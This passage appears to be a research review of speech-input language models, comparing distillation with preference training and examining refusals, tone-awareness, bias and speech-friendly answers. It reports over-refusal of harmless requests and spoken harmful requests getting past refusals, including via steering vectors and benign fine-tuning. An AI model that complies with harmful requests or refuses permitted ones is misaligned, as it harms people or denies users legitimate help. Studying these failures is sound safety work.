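To measure how much of Llama 3's helpfulness DiVA inherited, the study would have needed to include a third system, Llama 3 given the transcripts. If DiVA had inherited all of it, participants would have split about evenly between DiVA and Llama 3. With 522 ratings, the margin of error is at least four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate loss.

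DiVA's answers are probably worse when requests are spoken rather than typed. In *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), DiVA scored 4.68 and 4.29 out of 5 on two sets of open requests when they were typed, but only 3.67 and 3.54 when spoken. Qwen 2 Audio did about as well as DiVA on the spoken requests, scoring 3.74 and 3.43.

That near-tie is hard to reconcile with a 72% win rate. The two evaluations used different requests, and people comparing two answers side by side may notice differences that don't show up on a five-point scale. Nobody can check which kinds of request led to the user study's result, because Held and colleagues erased the recordings and stored only the votes to protect participants' privacy.

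The study by Held and colleagues also covers only single requests with text answers, which is a narrow use of a voice assistant. The exchanges were probably short, since each rating took less than a minute, including the time to record the request. The result might not hold for an assistant that speaks, because readers and listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study often favoured different answers.

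### Distillation or preference training

If y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO minimises

loss = − ln σ( β [ ln( P(y⁺ | a) / P₀(y⁺ | a) ) − ln( P(y⁻ | a) / P₀(y⁻ | a) ) ] )

Here P₀ is the model before this training, β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, and β is 1, the expression inside σ becomes ln 4, so σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

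The preference training loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly, whereas a distillation loss reaches its minimum when the model's answers to speech match the text model's answers. Distillation therefore aims to make a speech LLM as good as its text model and no better. Preference training can take the model beyond that point, toward whatever the preference pairs reward, but someone has to supply those pairs.

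*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* gives an example of what the pairs can add. The preferred answer in each pair is concise and conversational, and the rejected one is wordy and full of symbols. The training combines two losses:

loss = w × DPO loss + (1 − w) × ordinary loss on the preferred answers

Distilling from a text model that writes for readers would not teach this style.

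No published study appears to have compared distillation with training on speech preference data using the same speech-input backbone. Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-Omni, but did not include a preference-trained version. Held and colleagues suggest that DPO is why Qwen 2 Audio ignored its prompt far less often than the original Qwen Audio, but Qwen 2 Audio also had about seven times as much training audio, which may have contributed.

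The closest matched test concerns speech synthesis. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) compares supervised training on good samples with DPO, which also uses rejected samples. The synthesiser failed on 9.6% of difficult inputs after supervised training and on 8.3% after DPO. The 1.3-point difference is well within its standard error of about 3.2 points, so the rejected samples gave no measurable improvement.

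When training repeatedly used fresh samples from the model itself, failures fell to 1 in 78 with DPO and 2 in 78 with supervised training, again too close to rank the two methods. But judging whether a synthesiser has failed badly is often easier than judging which of two answers is more helpful. Rejected answers may therefore be more useful for training an assistant than they were here, so these results are weak evidence that distillation could replace preference training.

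A direct test would train two copies of the same speech LLM on the same spoken requests, one to match the text model's answers and the other on preference pairs. People would then compare both copies with the text model. The results might differ for helpfulness and style. The Japanese work suggests that developers could use the two methods one after the other.

### Refusals on AdvBench

VoiceBench's safety test uses AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests written for text models. Chen and colleagues converted the requests to speech with Google's synthesiser. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

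In Lu and colleagues' results, DiVA and DeSTA2.5 each refused 511 of the spoken requests (98.27%), and the cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B refused 510 (98.08%). Neither DiVA nor DeSTA2.5 was trained on speech preference data, so refusals seem at first to have carried over completely.

Chen and colleagues also tested several models on the typed versions, with these refusal rates in percent:

| System | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
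|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Llama 3.1 8B (cascade) | 96.54 | 98.08 |
| DiVA | 99.23 | 98.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73 | 96.73 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88 | 57.50 |
| VITA | 95.19 | 26.73 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46 | 11.35 |

LLaMA-Omni has the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as the cascade and still refused nearly all the typed requests, but it refused only 59 of the 520 spoken ones. Starting from a text model that refuses harmful requests is therefore not enough. Whether the model also refuses them when they are spoken depends on the training that connects speech to the backbone.

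In the cascade, the same text model refused eight more requests when it read Whisper's transcripts than when it read the originals, which gives a sense of the noise. That difference is larger than both DiVA's drop of five refusals from typed to spoken requests and the one-refusal difference between DiVA and the cascade.

### Why DiVA could refuse but not follow instructions

DiVA scored 39.15% on following spoken instructions, against the cascade's 69.53%. If the adapter garbles requests badly enough to cause that 30-point gap, it is surprising that DiVA's refusals are intact.

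The instruction test requires a fuller understanding of each request than AdvBench does. Its requests average 31 words and 11 seconds of audio, and the model has to follow every detail of the requested format. AdvBench requests average 12 words and under five seconds, about as long as the sentences DiVA trained on. A few words usually make the harm clear, so a model that understands the gist can refuse correctly.

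DiVA's training may also have favoured refusals over format-following, because its output loss covers only the first token. A model's decision to refuse is made close to that point, whereas following a format depends on the whole answer.

The scoring method is also generous, since it would probably count "Sorry, I cannot understand the recording" as a refusal. This is a realistic risk for models distilled from a text model's replies, because AudioChatLlama's training targets included many apologies in response to fragments that made no sense.

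An answer can also contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured Qwen2-Audio's answers to another set of harmful spoken requests in two ways. A search found refusal phrases in 62.0% of answers, and a model judge rated 51.6% as harmful. If both figures describe the same answers, at least 13.6% contained a refusal phrase and were still judged harmful.

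### Harder requests, and harmless ones that sound similar

Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, another open audio model, on spoken versions of four sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often the judge found that each model had complied.

| Requests | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Kimi-Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| SORRY-Bench | 27.50 | 12.50 |
| AJailBench | 48.76 | 17.00 |
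| Figstep | 51.60 | 15.60 |

On AdvBench, Qwen2-Audio looks almost as safe as a good text model. On Figstep, which includes questions such as how to make a fake bank statement, it complied about half the time. A near-perfect AdvBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse requests whose harm is less blatant. Lin and colleagues did not test DiVA or DeSTA2.5, so these results don't show whether those models would refuse more reliably.

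AdvBench also contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A speech LLM that inherits alignment has to answer whatever its text model answers as well as refuse whatever it refuses. Lin and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one with similar wording, such as how to get an official bank statement. They combined the results as a balanced refusal rate:

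balanced rate = (1 + harmful requests refused − harmless requests refused) / 2

A perfect model scores 100%, and one that refuses everything scores 50%. Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful Figstep requests and 21.6% of the harmless ones, for a score of 70.2%.

Kimi-Audio complied with none of the harmful AdvBench requests, but its balanced rate on the AdvBench pairs was only 60.77%. If it refused every harmful request, the formula implies that it also refused about 78% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would give it a perfect safety score and miss these refusals.

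### Defences that treat speech like text

The same paper tests whether safety methods from text and image models work on audio. One kind of defence adds a written instruction to refuse unethical requests. Two such prompts, AdaShield and FSD, raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful Figstep requests from 62.0% to 75.6% and 90.0% respectively. But refusals of the harmless ones also rose, from 21.6% to 36.0% and 63.6%, so the balanced rate fell in both cases.

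A general audio benchmark would not have revealed this side effect. The refusal rate was below 3% with either prompt on AIR-Bench, whose ordinary questions are far from the border between harmless and harmful.

The other kind of defence is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states as it writes:

h′ = h + αv

In text models, researchers often compute the vector v as the difference between average hidden states for two groups of requests. Lin and colleagues tried this with spoken requests in two ways, and both made Qwen2-Audio comply with more harmful requests. A vector pointing from harmful requests to harmless ones raised compliance on Figstep from 51.6% to 84.0%, and one pointing from requests the model had answered to ones it had refused raised it to 90.8%.

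Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model represents speech and text differently. Typed harmful and harmless requests had similar hidden states in the early layers and separated only in deeper ones, while spoken requests were separate from the start. The researchers conclude that steering cannot be based on hidden states computed from speech.

The first result may have a simpler explanation. Moving a harmful request's hidden state towards the average for harmless requests might make the request look harmless, so the model answers it. The second vector points towards refusal, so its failure is better evidence for their account. However, it did not fail in every case. On Kimi-Audio it raised compliance on Figstep from 15.6% to 30.7%, but it also raised the balanced rate from 61.4% to 79.7%.

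SARSteer, their own method, takes the refusal signal from text instead. For a set of harmful spoken requests, it compares the average hidden state with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" added to the input. The difference is the steering vector v. SARSteer then finds the ten directions along which the hidden states of harmless requests vary most and removes the part of v that lies along them:

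v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are those ten directions. Without this step, the vector would also push the model to refuse harmless requests.

SARSteer reduced Qwen2-Audio's compliance on Figstep from 51.6% to 10.8% and raised its balanced rate from 70.2% to about 80%. It reduced Kimi-Audio's compliance from 15.6% to 10.0% and raised its balanced rate from 61.4% to 88.8%.

So Qwen2-Audio can refuse these requests, but often doesn't when they are spoken. Distillation tries to make speech itself trigger the refusal. SARSteer's success suggests that the model already has an ability to refuse that such training could draw on. It does not show that training on ordinary recordings, which contain few harmful requests, is enough to make the model use that ability when it gets speech input.

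### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Refusals that carry over may be lost in later fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune an open audio model on recordings from their own field. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested how this affects safety when all the recordings are harmless.

Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni were fine-tuned by changing the backbone and leaving the audio encoder frozen. The training data in the main experiment was SD-QA, a set of spoken factual questions. Each model then received the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice, and a classifier counted the harmful answers.

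They also varied which recordings the models trained on. They measured the distance from each harmless recording to the nearest harmful request, either in the model's own audio encoder or by comparing transcripts. They then trained on the closest quarter, the farthest quarter or a random quarter of the data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Audio Flamingo 3 | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
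|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | 4.62 | 0.19 |
| Random quarter | 13.85 | 5.38 | 5.19 |
| Closest quarter, by the model's encoder | 14.81 | 58.08 | 30.09 |
| Closest quarter, by transcript | 20.19 | 87.12 | 9.42 |
| Farthest quarter, by transcript | 3.27 | 3.27 | 5.19 |
| Closest quarter, by transcript, as typed text | 2.12 | – | 16.35 |

The 87.12% is the worst case, from data chosen for its closeness to harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes on an ordinary mix can expect a rate closer to the random row, but the random results varied widely. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers 2.88% of the time after training on a random half of the data and 32.69% after a random three-quarters, so small differences in the table mean little.

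The input format also mattered, but its effect differed between the two models. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings weakened its refusals, while training it on their transcripts strengthened them. For Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts weakened refusals more than recordings did. Both models use Qwen2.5-7B as their text backbone, so the difference must come from how their developers connected speech to it and trained the result.

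Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. They argue that the small network Audio Flamingo 3 uses to compress the encoder's output moves speech far from the region where text training taught the model to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on almost unchanged, so its spoken and typed inputs stay closer together. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of training history and other differences.

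They also argue that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests and have only stopped refusing them. Part of the evidence is a refusal direction, the average hidden state for requests the original model refused minus the average for requests it answered. After fine-tuning on recordings, hidden states in the later layers moved much less along this direction. The measure is fragile for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so one of the two averages comes from a single request.

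Adding a system prompt that told the worst-affected models to refuse harmful requests cut their harmful answers on AdvBench to almost zero. This is better evidence that the models could still tell which requests were harmful, since such a drop would be unlikely otherwise. A developer relying on this kind of prompt should also test it on harmless requests, because Qwen2-Audio refused many of them under similar prompts.

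Choosing training data far from harmful requests protected Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, but Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers more often. Fine-tuning on data with written-out reasoning did less damage in the two models tested. These models sometimes began to comply, then recognised the harm while reasoning and stopped.

None of the three models combines a frozen backbone with a distilled adapter, as DiVA does. For a model like DiVA, the risk comes after distillation. Held and colleagues note that developers could fine-tune DiVA end to end to teach it about tone of voice. If that fine-tuning changes the backbone, it would be the kind of harmless training that weakened refusals here.

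A developer could try to prevent the damage to refusals by adding typed and spoken harmful requests to the training data, with the original text model's refusals as the targets. This would need no preference data, since the text model supplies the answers. The developer would have to measure refusals with both text and speech input to check whether it worked, because fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings and on transcripts had opposite effects.

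## Cases where the text model's answer is the wrong target

If training works perfectly, a speech LLM answers every recording exactly as its text backbone answers the transcript, so the inheritance equation holds and the text-speech gap is zero. People may still find it a poor voice assistant because the right answer sometimes depends on how the speaker sounds, the text model has faults of its own, and an answer that reads well can be hard to follow by ear.

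### One sentence with two right answers

Someone asks a voice assistant, "Can you tell me how to get home from here?" The assistant should give directions if the speaker sounds calm, but if they sound out of breath and frightened, it should first ask whether they are safe.

A text model receives the same words in both cases. Say it opens with directions with probability 0.95 and with a question about safety with probability 0.05. Targets made from the transcript alone teach the speech LLM those same probabilities for both recordings. If the model ignores the fear, its KL divergence is zero. If it asks the frightened speaker about safety nine times in ten, the divergence on that recording is

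KL = 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.1) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.9) ≈ 2.0 nats

The second model gives the better answer, and training would push it back towards the first.

Tone can still lower the loss in one way, by helping the adapter guess words it can't make out. A sobbing voice, for example, makes some sentences more likely than others. Once the words are clear, conveying tone doesn't lower the loss, and it raises the loss if the tone changes the answer.

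### What DiVA learned about tone

Held and colleagues tested this weakness on four sets of recordings where tone should matter. IEMOCAP has actors performing emotional scenes, and MELD has clips from the sitcom *Friends*. The sarcasm set has 690 television clips, half of them sarcastic, and the humour set has 7,614 extracts from TED talks, some of which made the audience laugh. The emotion scores are weighted F1, which combines how often the model is right when it names an emotion with the share of that emotion's examples it finds. The sarcasm and humour scores are accuracy in percent.

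| Model | Emotion (IEMOCAP) | Emotion (MELD) | Sarcasm | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 50.6 | 41.3 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| BLSP | 42.9 | 40.1 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 2 Audio | 33.4 | 37.7 | 55.5 | 50.6 |
| SALMONN | 17.4 | 31.7 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| Ultravox | 32.2 | 33.5 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen Audio | 9.4 | 3.0 | 49.7 | 54.5 |

DiVA scored highest of the six models on both emotion tests, which is surprising for a model trained only on transcripts. But in many of these clips the words reveal the emotion, as Held and colleagues point out. Billa's cascade, which never received the voice, scored 52% on emotion in television dialogue. Some of the other models also did badly for reasons unrelated to hearing. Qwen Audio answered "sadness" for more than 90% of the clips, while SALMONN and Qwen 2 Audio leaned towards "neutral". DiVA may have led mainly because it still followed the instruction to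 choose a label.

DiVA scored 52.6% on sarcasm and humour, which is within the range expected from chance. Guessing on the 690 evenly split clips would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time.

The later paper *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* tests models including DiVA and Qwen2.5-Omni on recognizing a speaker's emotion, sex, age and accent. Sex is a better test than emotion of whether a model uses the sound of the voice, because the words alone usually reveal little about whether a man or a woman is speaking. DiVA identified the speaker's sex correctly 46.8% of the time, compared with 89.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

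Held and colleagues suggest that DiVA has room for tone in the more than 400 adapter vectors that its input loss does not constrain. Their evidence is a count of tokens, which shows that the vectors could hold tone but not that they do. The output loss still affects these vectors, because the backbone reads them before it answers. Two recordings with the same words have the same target hidden state, so any trace of tone that shifted the hidden state would raise the loss, and tone could survive only in a form that barely affects the backbone.

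A direct test would be to train a classifier on the free vectors alone to separate calm and angry readings of the same sentence. Held and colleagues report no such test. They suggest further fine-tuning to teach DiVA about tone, which would need recordings whose right answers depend on the voice.

### Describing the voice to the text model

The simplest repair keeps the method and changes what the text model reads. If d is a written description of how the speaker sounds, the goal becomes

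P(y | a) = P(y | x, d)

If the transcript includes the label "(Emotion: Afraid)", the text model can answer a frightened speaker differently than it would from the words alone. The adapter then has to convey the fear to reproduce that answer.

Lu and colleagues generated DeSTA2.5's training answers from descriptions of this kind. On the paralinguistic tasks in Dynamic-SUPERB, DeSTA2.5 scored 63.71%, compared with 40.50% for a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama backbone and 29.21% for Qwen2-Audio. On tasks about the speaker's identity, it scored 56.10%, compared with 43.50% for the cascade.

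Descriptions alone do not guarantee a large gain. DeSTA2 also learned from them, but it scored 43.14% on the paralinguistic tasks, less than three points above the cascade. DeSTA2.5's larger dataset and more varied prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two versions.

Lu and colleagues also had DeSTA2.5 write a detailed caption of each recording, which they added to the cascade's Whisper transcript. This raised the cascade's paralinguistic score only to 45.93%, although DeSTA2.5 itself scored 63.71% when asked directly. A caption written before the question is asked can easily leave out the detail that matters, whereas the adapter's vectors are still available when the question arrives.

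What the model learns still depends on which traits the datasets label. On a second set of 180 tasks, DeSTA2.5 beat the cascade on average but did worse in two areas: speech quality and voice and hearing disorders, and phonetics and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Lu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of information about these areas in their training data. A developer who wants the model to notice slurred speech has to find recordings labeled for it, or a classifier that can label them.

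### Adding a vector for the voice

TextPro-SLM, the system in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (May 2026), instead changes the input by adding a single voice vector to the transcript.

That vector comes from a modified Whisper. Whisper learned to write transcripts and had little reason to keep pitch or loudness, so TextPro-SLM's developers gave it a second task. Another network has to rebuild the recording's spectrogram, a chart of how the energy at each frequency changes over time, from the transcript and the hidden states of Whisper's sixteenth decoder layer. The training loss is

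loss = transcription loss + average squared error in the spectrogram

The words don't determine pitch or speed, so the hidden states have to record them. To check this, the developers trained simple classifiers on the hidden states. With a one-layer classifier, accuracy on emotion rose from 33.8% for the original Whisper to 53.5%, and accuracy on speaker identity rose from 38.8% to 79.3%. Word errors on clean read speech fell too. The system then averages these states over the whole utterance:

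voice vector = (1/N) Σ pₙ

where pₙ is the hidden state for the nth of N tokens, and a small network converts the result to the width of the backbone's input.

The developers trained the backbone on about 700 hours of captions and labels for emotion, age, accent and sex. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those traits.

| Model | Emotion | Sex | Age | Accent | Average |
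|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 30.7 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.8 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 58.7 |
| TextPro-SLM 7B | 60.5 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| The same, no spectrogram task | 47.3 | 77.7 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 53.2 |
| The same, no training on voice traits | 51.8 | 28.5 | 43.6 | 16.1 | 35.0 |

The backbone in the last row received a vector that demonstrably holds information about the voice, but without training on voice traits it averaged 35.0%, about the same as DiVA. This bears on the argument about DiVA's free vectors, because supplying the information is evidently not enough if the backbone never learns to use it.

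Inserting a voice vector after every five text tokens, instead of using one per utterance, raised the average by only one point. It improved results on accent but worsened them on emotion.

These questions all ask the model to name a trait, but a voice assistant mostly has the harder task of taking the trait into account when it answers. TextPro-SLM's training targets for ordinary requests were the text model's answers to transcripts, so they don't reflect the speaker's voice. The model may be able to say, when asked, that a speaker sounds frightened, and still answer that speaker's request for directions without taking the fear into account.

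### Hearing a child and answering as if to an adult

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference between recognising a voice and acting on it. It uses requests that are harmless in themselves and varies only the sound. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, an angry speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. In other items, an adult asks a question while a child can be heard in the background.

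An answer counts as aware if it mentions the cue and then warns the speaker or declines. Before each test, the researchers reminded the model that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background. They also asked it directly about the cue, such as whether the voice was a child's or an adult's, and tested it again with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child". The table gives percentages for Gemini 3 Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni.

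| Cue | Model | Recognises it when asked | Acts on it in audio | Acts on it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child's voice | Qwen3-Omni | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Angry voice | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Angry voice | Qwen3-Omni | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
| Slurred speech | Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Slurred speech | Qwen3-Omni | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
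| Child in background | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Child in background | Qwen3-Omni | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |

In most of the failures, the model recognises the voice but doesn't use it in its answer. The standard version of Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in 0.5% of its answers. Wang and colleagues call this the speech grounding gap. GPT-4o-Audio gave direct answers to every request in a child's voice. One would expect this pattern from training on answers that don't depend on the voice, but none of the models they tested learned purely by distillation, and they didn't compare training methods.

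The recordings are mostly synthetic, but this probably matters little, since average scores moved by no more than 3.2 points when three adults recorded some of the same scripts. The scoring rule is a bigger concern because it gives no credit to an answer that sensibly tells a child to get an adult but doesn't mention the speaker's age. The models may therefore be somewhat safer than their scores imply. The scores for these four cues also cover only recordings that contain the cue, so a model that treated every caller as a child would do well on them but frustrate adults.

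For most of the cues, these results support describing the voice in text. Gemini 3 Pro handled a child's request properly in 85.0% of cases when the cue was written, so its answers to written cues would be much better training targets than its current answers to audio. A developer could pair each request with two descriptions, one of a child and one of an adult, and train on the text model's answer to each. This would need no preference data, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

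Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni mostly failed to calm angry speakers, even when they could read that the speaker was angry. Distilling their answers would pass on that failure, even with a better description of the speech. Another teacher might help, since the safest of three text-only models tested on the written cue responded well to anger in 88.8% of cases. But a different teacher has its own style and refusals, and in the DeSTA2.5 experiments the backbone sometimes collapsed when it trained on another model's answers.

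### When the assistant should ignore the voice

In other cases the text model's answer to the transcript alone is the right one. In VoxSafeBench's fairness tests, two voices, for example one male and one female, read the same script about their qualifications, and the model is asked which speaker would make the better chief architect. The model should say that the candidates are equal or that it can't tell. Qwen3-Omni chose the male voice whichever speaker came first.

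Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 69.3% of English questions about competence when the candidates' demographic traits were written out, 53.2% when the same kind of information was spoken, and 4.0% when only the voices differed. The forced choice made the models look worse than they were, but adding a neutral option raised the average neutral rate on voice-only questions only from 2.8% to 14.3%, which is still very low. Some of the bias also has a consistent direction. On jobs held mostly by women, Gemini 3 Flash's stereotyped choices outnumbered its counter-stereotyped ones by a margin equal to 44.8% of all its answers.

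A speech LLM trained only on transcripts has less opportunity to discriminate in this way, since it learns little about who is speaking. Adding descriptions of the voice removes that protection. DeSTA2.5's descriptions routinely include the speaker's sex, so the text model's stereotypes can enter the training answers. This risk is realistic, because even when asked in writing which of two equal candidates suits an occupation, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in only 56.4% of English cases and Qwen3-Omni in 23.2%.

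A developer therefore has to decide which traits should affect which requests. A speaker's age should change an answer about power tools but not one about arithmetic, except perhaps in its wording. An accent should not change the answer to a question about a job application. The developer could include the speaker's traits in the description only for requests where they matter, and use the transcript alone for the rest. The voice assistant would then learn from recordings of many voices that a question about a job application gets the same answer whoever asks it.

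### Copying the text model's faults

Llama 3 has a strong tendency to write Chinese and Japanese translations in Latin letters (pinyin and romaji). Held and colleagues compared DiVA's translations with Llama 3's and found that DiVA had inherited this tendency. The reference translations are in the native script, so even an accurate translation in Latin letters gets a BLEU score close to zero.

DiVA scored 12.2 on Chinese and 6.2 on Japanese, while the original Qwen Audio scored 25.1 and 22.5. On German, which has no such problem, the two were close, at 27.6 and 28.8. Ultravox, also built on Llama 3, scored 2.6 on Chinese and 0.2 on Japanese, though its translations were weak in most languages.

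A voice model could match its text model, with zero KL divergence, no forgetting and agreement between the two modes on every sentence, and still give a Japanese reader text that few Japanese people would choose to read. Comparisons with the text model can't reveal a fault that both models share, so a tester also needs references written by people or the judgments of users.

Some of these faults are easy to correct. If Llama 3 writes Japanese script when a typed instruction tells it to, a speech LLM that matches it under every instruction will do the same. Adding the instruction only when generating the training answers is riskier, as the DeSTA2 experiment with a captioning prompt suggests. Correcting the text model first and then regenerating the training answers is more thorough.

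Held and colleagues consider it acceptable for a voice assistant to inherit the text model's faults, because text models are improving quickly and each new one can become the next backbone. This argument is sound for faults that text developers notice and care about, but weaker for anything that only a voice assistant needs, since text developers have little reason to improve it.

Habits inherited from the text model can also be useful. On unfamiliar audio tasks, DeSTA2.5 often replied that it didn't have enough information instead of inventing an answer, which Lu and colleagues attribute partly to its Llama backbone.

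### Answers written to be read

Another problem for an assistant that speaks its answers is that its text model was trained on the judgments of people who had read the answers. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, gave 80 questions to GPT-4 and had three people rate each answer from 0 to 2, either as text or as synthesised speech.

| Quality | Read as text | Heard as speech |
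|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Listeners found the answers just as helpful and correct, but too long, too full of information and harder to follow, and all three lower scores were statistically significant. Listeners have to take in a long answer at the speed of the voice, whereas readers can skim or reread it. Consistent with this, Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners often favoured different answers.

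Cho and colleagues then tried to make answers easier to listen to. They wrote a system prompt based on radio-industry advice, such as using simple sentences and avoiding hyphenated adjectives. The prompt also ruled out lists and parentheses and told the model to give only the first three to five steps of a long procedure before asking whether to go on. Some versions added example answers. They also collected SpeechPref, a dataset of more than 20,000 pairs of answers that people compared only by listening, and used it for preference training on two small text models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B.

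Both methods helped, and they worked best together. Listeners preferred the combined version to the original model, or rated the two as tied, in 76.2% of comparisons on average. Counting ties raises this figure. If listeners had no preference and called a tie a fifth of the time, each model would be "preferred or tied" in 60% of comparisons. The evidence that preference training improves on the prompt alone is weaker. The combined version beat the prompt with examples by 19 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon, but each comparison used only 60 pairs of answers, so the smaller margin could easily be due to chance.

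Prompting alone made a large difference for GPT-4. Listeners preferred the prompted version or rated it equal to the original in 88.3% of comparisons. Its answers shrank from 182 words to about 40, and symbols that a voice can't pronounce, such as asterisks and brackets, fell from 35 per answer to fewer than one. Shorter answers were only part of the explanation, because Falcon's best version used much simpler language but wrote slightly longer answers than the original, 51 words against 45.

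If a prompt is enough to make the text model's answers suit listeners, a distilled speech LLM can learn that style too. The developer gives both models the same instruction, so the equation with an instruction on both sides still applies. This works only if the speech LLM follows typed instructions, which DiVA failed to do when trained on its output loss alone.

Short answers also make poorer training targets, as Shao and colleagues found when a prompt for concise conversation removed details such as the speaker's age. A developer might therefore train on long, detailed answers and add the instruction to be brief only when the assistant is in use. The adapter would learn to convey the details during training, and the backbone would select which ones to mention.

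Preference training can adapt a model's answers to speech more than a prompt can, but it may make the model worse at written tasks. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* measures this trade-off by testing each trained model on two versions of the same benchmark, one that rewards written-style answers and one that rewards answers suited to speech. Part of its training data is SpeechPref translated into Japanese. The preferences in SpeechPref came from people listening to English, and their judgments of what sounds natural or too long may not apply to Japanese.
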